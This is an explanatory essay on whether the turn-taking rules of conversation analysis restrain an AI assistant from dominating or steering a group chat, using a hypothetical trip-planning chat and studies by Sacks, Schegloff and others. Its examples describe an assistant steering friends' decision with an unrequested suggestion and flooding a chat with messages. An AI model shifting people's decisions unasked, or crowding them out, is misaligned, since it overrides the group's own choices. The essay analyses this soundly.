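# Do the turn-taking rules of conversation limit how far an AI assistant can dominate or steer a group chat?

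## The question and the ideas it rests on

Turn-taking is how people in a conversation settle, moment to moment, who speaks next. Sociologists have studied it in recordings of everyday talk since the 1960s and have described a small set of rules that lets people share the talk without a chairperson or an agenda. AI assistants now take part in typed group chats, and some choose when to post. Whether the rules of human talk restrain such an assistant depends partly on whether the worry is how much it says or how its messages affect the group's plans.

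Suppose four friends, Marta, Joel, Priya and Sam, are planning a long weekend in October in a group chat that includes an AI assistant. They have mostly settled on walking between mountain huts. Marta writes, to nobody in particular, "Does anyone know if the huts are still open then?" Two seconds later the assistant replies that two of the three huts stay open and the third closes at the end of September, and adds that cottages on the coast cost about half as much in October. Priya likes the idea of the coast. Sam asks how long the drive is. By the evening the friends have booked a cottage, and the assistant has not posted again.

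None of this breaks the turn-taking rules. In *To Searle on Conversation*, the sociologist Emanuel Schegloff points out that a speaker can ask a question without addressing it to anyone in particular. "More dessert anyone?" leaves open who will reply, whereas "Bill, you want some?" picks out Bill. Marta's question was also open, so if the assistant counts as a participant at all, it had as much right to answer as Joel did.

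### Dominating and steering

That single message changed the trip, so the assistant steered the friends, though it hardly dominated them. Steering a group means changing what it talks about, agrees on or decides, regardless of one's share of the talk. Dominating a group means taking a large share of the messages or words, or crowding out other people's turns. A turn is one participant's stretch of talk or, in typed chat, one posted message.

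Suppose instead that the assistant replies to every message the friends post, with bus times, rainfall figures, packing lists and a history of the huts. Half the messages in the chat come from the assistant, and Joel gives up on a joke because the screen keeps moving. The friends scroll past the assistant's messages and book the huts, as they had meant to from the start. The assistant dominates the chat but doesn't steer the decision. But an assistant can also steer a chat by dominating it. If Joel had been about to say that the huts were too expensive, the loss of that message might have changed the booking.

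Linguists who study conversation between people have made much the same distinction. Itakura and Tsui (2004), in *Gender and conversational dominance in Japanese conversation*, separate "sequential dominance", one speaker's tendency to control the direction of the talk, from "participatory dominance", a tendency to restrict the other's chances to speak by interrupting or talking over them. They count an attempt only when it succeeds, so a question that the other person ignores does not show dominance, nor does an interruption that the interrupter abandons while the first speaker keeps talking. Sequential dominance is close to steering, but it does not include influence on what people decide after the conversation.

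Itakura and Tsui also allow one turn to contain several moves, which helps explain the trip example. The assistant's message contained the answer Marta wanted and a remark about the price of cottages that nobody had asked for. If the friends had ignored the remark, it would have been a failed attempt at control. But Priya took it up, and the conversation turned to the coast. The sociologist Harvey Sacks, in a lecture that Itakura and Tsui quote, said that whoever asks the questions has partial control of a conversation. An answer can evidently give some control too, if it introduces something new.

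A small share of the talk is therefore weak evidence of little influence. Leone (2012), in *Content Domain and Language Competence in Computer-mediated Conversation for Learning*, summarises an earlier scheme by the linguist Per Linell and colleagues that distinguishes the quantity of talk, control over topics, and the balance between taking initiatives and responding. Leone also cites a warning from Linell and Luckmann that a person who holds power need not dominate the interaction. For example, a parent who is paying for the holiday can settle the matter by typing "No".

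In the trip chat nobody had called on the assistant. A summoned assistant posts only when someone mentions or addresses it. *DiscussLLM* (2025), a paper on teaching language models when to speak, calls this arrangement reactive. A proactive assistant reads the chat and decides for itself when to post, contributing "without waiting to be asked", as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) put it in *When Should AI Chime In?*. One product can work both ways. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the assistant decides from the context when to respond and when to stay quiet, and users can also call it by name.

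### What conversation analysis studies

Conversation analysis is the study of recordings of natural talk to find the practices that participants follow and hold each other to. Sacks, Schegloff and Gail Jefferson developed it within sociology in the 1960s. *Conversation Analysis* (Goodwin and Heritage, 1990), a review of the field, describes how it departed from the linguistics and sociology of the time. Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, regarded actual talk as too disorderly to be worth studying and worked with sentences they had made up. Sociologists mostly explained orderly conduct by values that people had absorbed in childhood, and paid little attention to the conduct itself. The founders of conversation analysis instead assumed that the detail of talk, including hesitations and overlaps, might be orderly.

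That assumption is why conversation analysts insist on recordings. Somebody taking notes in the room will miss a half-second silence or a word begun and abandoned, and nobody can go back to check. Role plays and experiments narrow what people do. Made-up dialogue contains only what its author already believes about talk, so a conversation analyst would rightly reject the trip chat as data. With a recording, other researchers can examine the same stretch of talk again and ask new questions about it.

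The method also needs a way to tell how the participants, rather than the analyst, understood an utterance. For this, Goodwin and Heritage stress sequence. To respond suitably, each speaker has to work out what the previous speaker was doing, and the response shows that understanding. When Priya answers the remark about cottages by saying that the coast sounds nice, she treats it as a suggestion for the trip, though she could have treated it as a stray fact. The analyst can see this in her reply without guessing at anyone's thoughts.

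Turn-taking is the best-known subject of this work. In 1974, after some six years of working with tape recordings, Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson published *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation*, which listed facts that any account of turn-taking would have to fit. Overwhelmingly, one person talks at a time, and overlaps are common but brief. The order of speakers and the length of their turns vary, and the number of turns each person gets is not fixed in advance. To account for such facts, they proposed a set of rules for who may or must speak when the current speaker could be finished. They compared turns to goods in an economy, because people seek or avoid them and the way they are allocated affects how many each person gets. This comparison bears directly on domination. It bears less directly on steering, since they also listed what people say among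 the things not fixed in advance.

### Regularity, norm and mechanical limit

Whether the rules limit an assistant depends on what "limit" means. Suppose the assistant in the friends' chat never posts twice in a row for a month. This may be only a regularity, meaning what usually happens. It may reflect a norm, a standard to which participants hold one another, so that a second post in a row would bring a complaint or a demand for an explanation. Or it may come from a mechanical limit, with the chat software refusing a second post from the assistant until a person has written something. The month's messages would look the same in all three cases. The difference shows only when something prompts the assistant to post again, such as a new version of the model or an unusually lively evening. If the pattern was only a regularity, the assistant posts again and nobody has grounds to object. If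 there is a norm, the friends have grounds to object once the message has appeared. If there is a mechanical limit, the software keeps the message from appearing.

Conversation analysts claim to have found norms in conversation, not just regularities. Their simplest example is the adjacency pair, two linked turns of which the first makes the second expected, such as a greeting and a greeting in return. People treat a missing reply as more than a slightly rare event. Goodwin and Heritage call the reply "noticeably absent", and the person who spoke first may try again, or conclude that the other is deaf, distracted or offended. On their account, the pair describes a procedure by which people constrain each other and "hold one another accountable", and an unreturned greeting is as good evidence for it as a returned one.

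The philosopher John Searle doubted that the turn-taking rules were really rules. In England, the rule that drivers keep left helps cause them to do so. Searle thought that turn-taking rules play no such part in conversation and merely describe what people do. Schegloff replied with evidence from recordings. Speakers nearing a point where a sentence could end sometimes speed up and run into the next sentence without a breath, to keep others from coming in. This makes sense only if they expect others to treat the end of the sentence as a chance to speak. Schegloff was willing to call such things "practices" instead of "rules", but maintained that participants take them into account. This seems a good answer for human speakers, because a mere regularity would give nobody a reason to hurry. It does not automatically apply to an assistant, whose well-timed messages might copy the pattern without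 any such expectation.

Computer scientists were arguing over a version of this problem decades before language models. Graham Button argued in 1990 that computers could not converse, because the rules in a program are a different kind of rule from those of conversation. Chapman (1992) explains in *Computer Rules, Conversational Rules* that a program's rules directly produce the machine's behaviour and the machine cannot break them, whereas people can break a conversational rule that still applies to them. Chapman's example is the rule that people shake hands when introduced. Anyone can keep their hands in their pockets, but the other person may think them rude and hold it against them.

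Chapman agreed with Button that programmers who had typed conversational rules into their systems had turned the rules into something else, but denied that this ruled out conversation with computers. Chapman's counterexample was Ethernet, a way of linking computers in a local network in which only one machine may transmit at a time. A machine cannot detect in advance that another is about to start, so two sometimes transmit together and garble both messages. They then detect the collision and follow a procedure for sending again. The rule against simultaneous transmission therefore applies even when machines break it, and no machine needs to have it stored. The network lacks the social force of a norm, which Chapman considered the hard part. Chapman thought a system might come some way towards it if it could give reasons for what it had done, repair misunderstandings and negotiate over who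 was at fault.

Language models have since blurred Button's contrast. Someone can instruct an assistant in plain English to post only when it has something useful to add, and the assistant may still post something useless. Although the instruction is part of the software, it doesn't mechanically limit the assistant and is more like a house rule that a guest can break.

Stevanovic (2023), in *Accountability and interactional inequality*, argues that norms work mostly because people expect that someone could call them to account. But participants often let a violation pass to keep the conversation moving, and those with more power can break expectations with few consequences. Stevanovic offers the mechanism behind this inequality as hypotheses for testing, and writes only about people. The argument still suggests asking whether an assistant has something to lose by breaking a norm and whether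 the others in the chat are prepared to object, because those are the conditions under which a norm restrains a participant. Joel would be embarrassed if the others told him he was hogging the chat. The assistant has no standing among friends to protect, and whether it posts less after a complaint depends on how its makers built it and on what remains in the text it reads.

A mechanical limit doesn't depend on anyone feeling embarrassed, but it can act only on what software can detect, and software detects messages, words and seconds far more easily than influence. A cap of one post an hour would have stopped the packing lists and the rainfall figures but let through the message about the coast.

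### Measuring the two

Message share is the proportion of a chat's messages that one participant produces, and word share is the proportion of its words. Suppose the friends post 20 messages between them each evening, averaging eight words, for a total of 160 words. On the first evening the assistant posts one message of 40 words. Its message share is 1/21, about 5 per cent, and its word share is 40/200, or 20 per cent. On the second evening it posts 20 messages of 60 words each, so its message share is 50 per cent and its word share is 1,200/1,360, about 88 per cent. An assistant that writes long messages can have a modest message share but an overwhelming word share, so a study that reports only one of them omits important information.

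Inequality of participation concerns how evenly the members of a group contribute. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, define it as the variance in the number of turns among the human members. If the four friends post 8, 6, 4 and 2 messages, the mean is 5, the squared distances from the mean are 9, 1, 1 and 9, and the variance is the average of those distances, which is 5. If each friend had posted five times, the variance would be zero. The assistant's messages are not counted, so it could post 20 or 200 without changing the result, as long as the friends' own counts stayed the same. The variance also grows with the length of a chat. If every friend posted twice as often, it would rise to 20, although each person's share would be the same. The measure is therefore suited to comparing discussions of similar length.

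A measure of steering has to include the outcome. Parisi and colleagues had groups divide a sum of money among charities after discussions with and without an AI facilitator, an assistant whose job is to help the discussion along. They measured the shift in the group's decision as the difference, in percentage points, between a charity's average share with the facilitator and its average share without one. They kept this shift separate from consensus, the degree to which members agree with each other, which can stay the same when the decision changes. For example, if three people would each have given a charity 50 per cent but each give it 40 per cent after a facilitated discussion, they agree perfectly in both cases, although the charity's share is ten points lower. Changes of topic are harder to quantify. Linell's scheme, as Leone reports it, measures them roughly by counting the new content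 words that each speaker introduces.

The shift is informative because it can be compared with groups that had no assistant. People change their minds in discussion anyway, so a simple before-and-after difference would include the members' influence on each other as well as the assistant's. The trip chat has no such comparison, and Priya may have had the coast in mind all week.

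## Conversation analysis: who may speak next, and what the rules leave open

Marta's question about the huts wasn't addressed to anyone in particular, so anyone in the chat could answer it. This follows from one of four rules that Sacks and colleagues proposed in 1974. The rules describe speech and are easiest to understand through a spoken example, so suppose the friends are planning the trip around Marta's kitchen table, without an assistant.

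### Turn units and the four rules

A speaker builds a turn out of units, which in English can be sentences, clauses, phrases or single words. Units work for turn-taking because listeners can tell roughly what will complete a unit before it ends. Sacks and colleagues infer this from how promptly people reply. In one of their recordings, somebody mentions an evening class, a second person asks "On Mondays?", and the first starts to answer without waiting to hear whether the phrase will grow into a sentence. Intonation helps, since "what" as a complete question sounds different from "what" as the start of a longer one.

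A point where the current unit could be complete, so that someone else may start, is a transition-relevance place. Having a turn entitles a speaker to one unit, up to the first such place. There the rules apply, which Sacks and colleagues set out in this order:

- **Rule 1a.** If the current speaker has picked someone to speak next, that person has the right and the obligation to speak, and nobody else has either.
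- **Rule 1b.** If the current speaker has picked nobody, anyone else may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn.
- **Rule 1c.** If the current speaker has picked nobody and nobody else starts, the current speaker may go on.
- **Rule 2.** If the current speaker does go on, rules 1a to 1c apply again at the next transition-relevance place, and at every later one, until somebody else takes over.

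Under rule 1a, the current speaker chooses the next one, which conversation analysts call current-selects-next. Rule 1b lets someone start without being chosen, which they call self-selection. If several people try to start at once, the part of rule 1b called the first-starter rule gives the turn to whoever started first.

A speaker usually picks who talks next by combining the first half of an adjacency pair, such as a question or a complaint, with some way of showing whom it is for, such as a name or a look. Neither is normally enough alone. An answer, for example, is plainly meant for the person who asked, but it leaves the next turn open, just as Marta's question about the huts did. Sometimes the situation shows whom a turn is for. If two couples are talking and one person suggests going to the cinema, that person has picked a member of the other couple, because people don't hear the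 suggestion as an invitation to the speaker's own spouse.

The order of the rules prevents two people from having a right to the same turn. Without it, Marta, the current speaker, could pick Sam while Joel picked himself, and both would be rightful next speakers. Since rule 1a comes first, Joel may start only if Marta has picked nobody. If Joel and Priya both want an open turn, the first-starter rule gives it to whoever starts first.

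The later rules also affect how people use the earlier ones. If Marta wants Sam to speak next, she needs to pick him before her first unit could be complete, because at that point Joel may come in. Joel needs to start promptly, because if he hesitates, Marta may carry on and pick Sam after all. Both feel this pressure whether or not anyone takes the opportunity.

In these terms, a summoned assistant speaks only when someone has picked it, under rule 1a. A proactive assistant can also use rule 1b.

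### The rules in a short exchange

Marta asks, "Sam, can you get the Friday off?" Her first word shows that she is asking Sam, but he waits until "off", where the question could be complete, before answering, "I think so." Rule 1a obliges him to speak at that point, and if he said nothing, the others would attribute the silence to him.

Sam has picked nobody, so Marta, Joel and Priya may all speak next. Priya starts first, with "We could take the night train." Joel starts a fraction later, gets as far as "But" and stops. Nobody else speaks in the pause after "train", so Priya uses rule 1c and adds, "It gets in at six." Under rule 2, the whole set of rules now applies again. Priya has nothing more to say and still nobody else speaks, so she picks Joel by adding, "doesn't it, Joel?" Sacks and colleagues describe tag questions like this one as a general way to end a turn.

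Joel has to answer, and says, "Half past." Marta begins, "Well, if we", but Sam comes in just behind her with "Half past what?" The turn is Marta's under the first-starter rule, but she gives way because a person who has not understood the last turn can often displace someone who started earlier. Sam's question picks Joel without naming him, since only Joel can explain what he meant, and Joel answers, "Six."

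Then nobody speaks. Rule 1b allows the others to start and rule 1c allows Joel to continue, but neither rule requires anyone to speak. After both options go unused several times, the silence becomes a lapse. A silence after Marta's opening question could not have become a lapse, however long Sam took to answer, because he already had the next turn.

In most real exchanges, one person takes an open turn after a very short pause and the rest stay quiet. Sacks and colleagues still count that person as a first starter, because they reason that somebody else would have spoken if he or she had been slower. Starting fast takes some preparation, since the opening words commit a speaker to a kind of sentence. Words such as "well", "but" and "so" make this easier because a person can say them before settling on the rest. The rules also give people a reason to listen besides interest or politeness,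 since anyone who might want to speak has to follow each turn to its end to find out whether the speaker has chosen who speaks next.

### No limit on shares, length or content

The rules govern one change of speaker at a time, regardless of how much each person has already said. At each transition-relevance place, the current speaker can pick anyone, anyone else can start, or the current speaker can go on, so everyone present is a possible next speaker. Sacks and colleagues conclude that the rules provide for "any over-all distribution of turns".

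The way they count turns does set a loose limit on how many one person can take. When a speaker continues under rule 1c, the extra words can count as part of the same turn. So unless the conversation lapses, nobody takes two turns in a row, and Priya can have at most ten of any 20 consecutive turns. Typing removes this limit, because one person can post several messages in a row.

The rules set no such ceiling on words. They set a minimum turn length of one unit but no maximum. A speaker can choose a long type of unit, extend a sentence before it reaches a point of possible completion, and then add more sentences for as long as nobody else starts speaking. Suppose Priya takes ten of the 20 turns and uses 50 words in each, while the others say only "mm" or "right" in the ten between. She has produced 500 of the 510 words, or 98 per cent, and nobody has broken a rule. The rules would also have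 allowed the assistant's share on the second evening in the group chat, 88 per cent of the words, if the conversation had been spoken.

The rules also do not restrict what people say in their turns, unlike those of a ceremony, where the wording may be fixed in advance, or a news interview, where one side asks and the other answers. A person who wants to pick the next speaker does need a suitable kind of utterance, such as a question. But there are many to choose from, adding a tag question turns almost any statement into one, and nobody has to pick the next speaker.

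A person may end up with a large share of the talk without having sought it, if the way turns pass from one speaker to the next favours some people. The order of speakers varies, but not at random. Sacks and colleagues therefore urged caution about the view of Robert Bales, a social psychologist who studied small groups, that the time a member spent speaking was practically a direct index of the power that member had tried to exercise.

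### What makes turns shorter or shares less equal

When two people talk, the one who isn't speaking is always next. If Marta and Sam are alone, Sam can let several chances go by and still be sure of a turn. Once Joel joins them, Sam has to take the first opportunity, because Joel may otherwise start and then pick Marta. Marta knows this and has reason to fit her point into a single unit before somebody comes in. Sacks and colleagues therefore expect pressure toward shorter turns when three or more people are talking.

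That pressure limits how long a turn lasts but not how many turns a person takes, and it depends on other people wanting to speak. If Marta, Joel and Sam would rather listen to Priya, the pressure disappears and she can talk for ten minutes. There is also little pressure on a person who has already talked so much that the others have stopped trying to speak.

A second influence tends to make the distribution of turns less equal. The person who spoke just before the current speaker is more likely to speak next than if turns were shared evenly. Sacks and colleagues call this a bias in turn order, and it is called last-as-next bias here. In one of their recordings, Ben mentions a garage sale, Lori asks "Where", and Ben replies that it is on Third Avenue. Lori's question can only be for Ben. Questions that clear up a misunderstanding generally return the turn to the previous speaker in this way,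 and a speaker who realizes that a reply has missed their point also has a reason to speak again immediately.

The bias makes no difference in a two-person conversation, because the speakers alternate anyway. A strict version would leave out one person in a group of three and two in a group of four. The rules for choosing speakers allow the bias but do not create it, since a speaker's choice of the next person takes priority over anyone else's wish to start.

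A transcript in Schegloff's *Parties and Talking Together* (1995) shows how hard it can be to get between two people who are answering each other. Three men are talking in a used furniture store in the Bronx. James wants to know who broke a window in the building he looks after, and Vic wants credit for sweeping up the glass. Mike tries seven times to tell James that the culprit could at least have let him know. He abandons four attempts when he overlaps with another speaker, and finishes two without getting any response. On the seventh, he speaks with almost no overlap, and James agrees with him. Schegloff uses this single episode to study overlapping talk, not to measure how much each person talks, but it does show that James and Vic could keep Mike out just by continuing to talk to each other, without deliberately silencing him.

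Counting turns per person can mislead, because on Schegloff's account in the same paper, the rules distribute turns among parties, and a party can contain several people. Three couples planning an evening may talk as three parties for a while and later as six individuals. In another of his recordings, Reuben and Frieda arrive for dinner with what they take to be good news about a friend in hospital. When Kathy says she already knows, Reuben and Frieda both express surprise at the same moment. They are speaking as one party, the bearers of the news, rather than competing for the turn. If Marta and Joel were a couple and Marta spoke for both about who would drive, the variance in the number of turns would rise, but Joel might have no reason to object.

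Once there are four people, a conversation can split in two, which is called a schism. At another recorded dinner, Lori is asking Ben about his new glasses with a built-in hearing aid when Max asks whether the salami is dry. Bill answers Max, and for a time there are two conversations. Any two people who haven't had a turn for a while can start talking to each other, so a speaker who wants to keep everyone in the same conversation has a reason to spread the turns around.

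This limits domination somewhat, but Sacks and colleagues call it equivocal because people can also distribute turns in a way that encourages others to split off. Priya and Sam, for example, may be able to discuss the train without interruption by ignoring Marta and Joel. A split also doesn't reduce the dominant speaker's share among those who stay. If Marta and Joel drift off to talk about work, Priya can keep talking to Sam for as long as he will put up with it.

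Since speaking is mostly optional, talk can also stop. In one transcript, two people chatting about boots and brushes fall silent for 14 seconds, then one admires the other's sweater, and they fall silent again for 90 seconds. These silences don't mean that anything has gone wrong. But the same freedom means that nothing in the rules brings in somebody quiet. If Joel has said nothing for half an hour, he will speak only if somebody picks him or he starts by himself.

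### Questions and the replies they call for

If turn-taking leaves content open, people must steer each other by other means. The most familiar is the adjacency pair, in which a complaint calls for an apology or a denial, an invitation for an acceptance or a refusal, and an addressed question for an answer. According to Sacks and colleagues, the pair makes an answer the fitting thing to say, while the turn-taking rules give the next turn to the person who should say it.

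A reply can fit the previous turn without complying with it. In one recording, someone points out that it isn't break time yet, and another speaker replies, "I finished my box, so shut up." The second speaker rejects the challenge entirely but still has to talk about the break. Much of a first move's influence comes from setting the topic. When Marta asks Sam whether he can get the Friday off, he may say no, but his answer will still be about Friday, and a trip starting on Saturday becomes a little less likely to come up.

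Asking questions gives partial control of a conversation, but less reliably in a group. Between two people, the questioner gets the turn back after the answer and can ask again, as lawyers and interviewers do. In a group, nobody has to return the turn to the questioner. Sacks and colleagues quote a conversation in which Sharon asks Mark whether he has come to talk to Karen. Mark says that he and Karen are having a fight because she went out with Keith and not with him. Ruthie laughs, and Karen speaks next, telling Mark that he never asked her out. Sharon's question started the exchange, but she lost control of it after one answer. A questioner in a group keeps the initiative only if the others let the questions continue, or if the last-as-next bias happens to return the turn to the questioner.

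### Summaries that change what people said

A speaker can also influence the talk by saying what it amounts to, in a turn that conversation analysts call a formulation. In the encyclopedia entry *Formulation*, Kurhila and Radice (2023) trace the narrower use of the term to John Heritage and Rod Watson. In 1979, Heritage and Watson distinguished formulations of gist, which summarise what another person has just said, from formulations of upshot, which draw out what it implies. In both, the speaker deletes some of the earlier talk, selects some of it, and transforms what remains.

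Their example comes from an interview with a "Slimmer of the Year". The winner describes feeling protected by a shell, looking fifty while at college, and spending a weekend alone that nearly ended in the river. The interviewer replies that the winner had really been prepared to commit suicide because of being "a big fatty". The interviewer drops most of the story, keeps the despair, and puts into plain and rather brutal words what the winner had only hinted at, including a cause. The winner says "Yes, because" and carries on from there.

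That easy agreement is fairly typical. A formulation calls for the other person to confirm or reject it, and according to Kurhila and Radice, people often treat it as leading towards agreement. Exceptions include the exaggerated formulations that some psychotherapists seem to offer to draw a denial.

Back at the table, suppose Sam has said he likes the coast, Joel has worried about the drive, and Marta hasn't committed herself. Priya says, "So we're all up for the coast, then." She has steered the group with one short, well-timed turn by leaving out Joel's worry and treating Marta's silence as consent. Joel can still object, but he now has to contradict a statement about what everybody wants, when before he was only raising a difficulty with a plan. If he lets it pass, the others may reasonably think the matter is settled.

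Research on formulations has focused on settings where one person's job is to manage the talk. Kurhila and Radice report that therapists use them to interpret a client's words psychologically, move the session along and collect a history for later work. Roca-Cuberes (2014), in *Conversation analysis and the study of social institutions*, compares formulations in psychiatry and journalism to show how people adapt the same practice to different institutions. Lohrová's *Having a business conversation with oneself?* describes how speakers in business meetings sometimes formulate their own earlier words, which lets them restate a proposal without waiting for someone else to sum it up. Among friends, summarising is no one's job, so whoever volunteers to do it, including an AI assistant that offers a recap, gets the first chance to say what happened in the discussion.

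### Correction and who controls a person's words

The way people deal with mistakes in conversation gives speakers some control over their own words. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks studied what they called repair, the handling of trouble in speaking, hearing or understanding. Repair includes searching for a forgotten name and rewording a sentence that contained no error. They found that speakers mostly repair their own talk, and that the others present act in ways that let them.

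The opportunities to correct a problem in what someone has said come in a regular order. The speaker can fix it before the turn ends or just after. If the speaker doesn't, someone else can point it out in the next turn, and the speaker can fix it in the turn after that. Others usually wait until the turn is complete, and often a little longer, although turn-taking generally favours prompt starts. When they do come in, they mostly point out the problem without correcting it.

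In a children's game of water tag, Steven, who is "it", counts aloud and says "eleven" after "six". Susan could have told him the right number, but she lets him finish and then asks, "Eleven? eight, nine, ten?" He repeats the mistake. Nancy asks, "Eleven?", and he says, "Seven, eight, nine, ten." Susan replies, "That's better."

Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction. They use "preference" to mean a feature of how people organise sequences of turns, not a wish. When people correct somebody else outright, they often soften it, as a man called Bill does at a dinner when he suggests that a bird call is "Quail, I think". The explanation is that anyone who understands a turn well enough to correct it could also reply to it, so if they correct it instead, the speaker tends to hear disagreement. Adults correct children more freely, an apparent exception that may extend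 to anyone who is not yet competent in some area. Schegloff and colleagues are tentative about this exception because they had few recordings with children in them.

The preference for self-correction works against steering a conversation by correcting what others say. If Priya says that the train gets in at six and Joel believes it is half past, he will usually ask "Six?" and let her reconsider. She keeps control of her statement and can correct or confirm it. A participant who rewrites other people's statements, even accurately, departs from that practice and risks treating them as learners.

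A person can also use repair to steer. Almost anything someone says can need repair, since Schegloff and colleagues found nothing that they could exclude in principle. Sam can therefore delay any proposal by asking "What do you mean, the coast?", and his question can take priority even if someone else started speaking first. Until he gets an answer, the group has to return to what was already said. He may be confused, or he may be stalling because he dislikes the sea.

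### How people deal with violations

People in conversation cannot call on an outside authority to enforce the rules, so they have to deal with problems themselves. Sacks and colleagues list some of the ways they do this, including stopping early when two people speak at once, saying "excuse me", repeating words that someone else drowned out, asking "Who, me?", and complaining about interruptions. The most common remedy is itself a small breach of the rules, because ending an overlap normally requires someone to abandon a turn before it reaches a point where it could be complete.

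Schegloff, in *Overlapping talk and the organization of turn-taking for conversation* (2000), looks more closely at what happens when two people talk at once. He thinks speaking one at a time is less a matter of politeness than a condition of getting anything done through talk. Societies add etiquette, which gives people another reason to comply. For the conversation to continue, it doesn't matter which speaker gives way, though it may matter a good deal to the speakers.

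In *Parties and Talking Together*, Schegloff observes that when two people compete for a third person's attention, the one the third person looks at tends to keep the turn. The other tends to drop out, but sometimes gets louder instead. He offers this as a casual observation, not a systematic finding. If he is right, listeners can mildly penalize a speaker by looking at someone else, without having to complain.

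Many overlaps call for no sanction. Schegloff sets aside four kinds in his first account of how people resolve overlap. A listener may start just as the speaker is visibly finishing, say "mm hm" to show that the speaker should continue, help with a word the speaker can't find, or join in something people properly do together, such as laughing or offering congratulations. A study that simply tallied simultaneous talk would wrongly count all of these as attempts to take over.

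All these remedies concern who has the turn now, and none addresses how many turns a person has taken. If Priya has taken ten out of 20 turns, each time by waiting for the previous speaker to finish and then speaking first, Joel cannot accuse her of breaking the turn-taking rules. He can still say, "Let somebody else have a go," but then he is appealing to fairness or good manners, and whether it works depends on how much Priya minds being thought selfish.

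### Turns fixed in advance

A group that wants equal shares of the talk can use a different arrangement. Sacks and colleagues order forms of talk by how much people arrange the turns in advance. Conversation is at one end, since its participants allot one turn at a time. Debate is at the other end, where a formula assigns all the turns to the two sides and may specify that a particular turn will be a rebuttal. Chaired meetings are in between. The chair may speak first and again after each other speaker, and uses these turns to decide who goes next.

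Allotting turns in advance can guarantee equal speaking time. If four debaters have five minutes each, nobody needs to compete for a turn, but only one of them can speak next at any given moment, even if the others have just had good ideas. In conversation, everybody has a chance to speak next at every transition-relevance place, but there is no method for equalizing how much each person speaks overall. Turns also grow longer as people fix more of them in advance, because a debater doesn't have to worry that a rival will come in at the end of a sentence.

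The chair's position shows again why shares are hard to interpret. A chair who speaks first and after every other speaker takes ten turns in a meeting of 20, but only a tiny share of the words if most of those turns are as short as "Thank you. Sam?" The chair doesn't dominate by talking, but does choose whose views the others hear, and in what order, which may well affect what they decide.

Even a strict order of speaking leaves room for persuasion. Sacks and colleagues quote the anthropologist Ethel Albert's account of public discussion in Burundi, where people speak in order of rank. A junior speaker first agrees with the senior one, deferring to them as older and wiser, and may then argue the opposite view without causing offence, because they have shown proper respect.

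Sacks and colleagues suspected that conversation is the basic form of talk and that debates and meetings are modifications of it. Schegloff (1999), in *Discourse, pragmatics, conversation, analysis*, acknowledges that others have questioned this. He adds that forms of talk differ not only in turn-taking but also in repair, the organisation of sequences and the overall structure of an occasion. Whichever form came first, the friends can go round the table once if they want to be certain that everyone has a say. If they want a guaranteed limit on anyone's share, including an assistant's, they have to set one in advance, because ordinary turn-taking will not produce it.

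### Objections to the model

Sacks and colleagues wrote that their model was certainly incorrect or insufficient in several respects, but they defended the type of model it was, one in which participants manage turns locally and by interacting with each other. O'Connell and Kowal (1990) objected to that type of model in *Turn-taking*, a self-described "radical critique" of the research tradition, with the 1974 paper as its principal representative. They argued that a formal approach had deliberately and unsuccessfully left out what people talk about and why. In their view, the final test of a conversation is whether it fulfils the purposes of the people in it, and a smooth exchange of turns cannot substitute for that.

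The friends could easily meet one standard and fail the other, for example by never interrupting each other and leaving no awkward gaps, but making a booking that three of them regret. This is a weaker objection to the rules than it seems, because Sacks and colleagues left content out on purpose, so that the same rules could serve people with any business to conduct. They assigned the constraints on content to the organisation of sequences. Schegloff complains in *Parties and Talking Together* that too many people believe conversation analysts study only turn-taking, and the work on repair and on questions and answers supports his point.

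The objection still has some force when it comes to purposes. Adjacency pairs, formulations and repair show how one turn affects the next few, but not whether the group achieved what its members wanted or who brought about the outcome.

Carole Edelsky questioned the idea of a single speaker with a right to the turn in *Who's got the floor?* (1981). She had set out to look for sex differences in five informal committee meetings, but found that most ways of laying out the talk on a page failed to capture what the meetings had felt like, and that each layout introduced its own bias. In many episodes, no identifiable person held the floor. According to Herring's (2010) summary in *Who's Got the Floor in Computer-Mediated Conversation?*, Edelsky distinguished a linear, hierarchical floor, where most of the participants were men, from a collaborative, more egalitarian one, in which women and men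 took part equally.

Schegloff's reply to this type of evidence, which he does not address to Edelsky in particular, is that people aim to speak one at a time but do not always manage it. The evidence is that when they fail, they cut themselves off, start again, or wait for the other person to finish. A crowd chanting at a football match does none of this, because its aim is to make noise together. He adds that much of the overlap in ordinary talk is harmless, for the reasons already given.

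This answers the charge that frequent overlap refutes the rules. It is less convincing for long stretches in which several people develop an idea together and nobody treats the overlap as a problem. Setting cooperative overlap aside first makes it easier to conclude that the remaining cases are competitive. Schegloff later returns to the excluded cases and notes that people sometimes treat even a usually harmless overlap as trouble, so the exclusion isn't a trick. But it is still fair to ask whether people in a lively committee discussion are aiming for one speaker at a time.

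The answer affects what we can infer from a count of turns. If only one person can hold the floor at a time, Joel cannot speak while Priya takes her turn. On a collaborative floor they can both talk at once, and her 20 quick remarks may be helping him along.

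## Studies of typed chat between people

The people in Edelsky's committee meetings could develop an idea together because they could hear each other as they spoke. In a typed chat, several people can also contribute at once, but nobody can read a message until its author sends it. Researchers have studied turn-taking under this condition since the 1990s. Most have worked from saved chat logs, but a few have also recorded participants' screens, which show the typing, pausing and deleting that logs leave out.

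### Writing first and taking the turn afterwards

A speaker takes a turn by starting to talk, then builds it while others listen. *To Send or Not to Send* (Markman, 2005) describes the reverse order in chat, where people build a turn first and claim the floor only when they press "send".

Suppose Priya spends 40 seconds typing five sentences in favour of the night train. Until she posts them, the others can't tell when she is nearing a point where she could be finished. Joel can't start just as she ends, murmur "mm hm" halfway through, or talk over her. Her message appears all at once, so the first chance to respond comes after its last word. At Marta's kitchen table, Joel would have had four earlier chances, one after each of her first four sentences.

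Projectability is conversation analysts' term for the ability to foresee the end of a unit. Koivisto, Vepsäläinen and Virtanen (2023), in *Conversation Analytic Perspectives to Digital Interaction*, conclude that it does not apply to written messages in the way it applies to speech. Messages still have units, since they can contain a question, an offer or a greeting that calls for a particular kind of reply.

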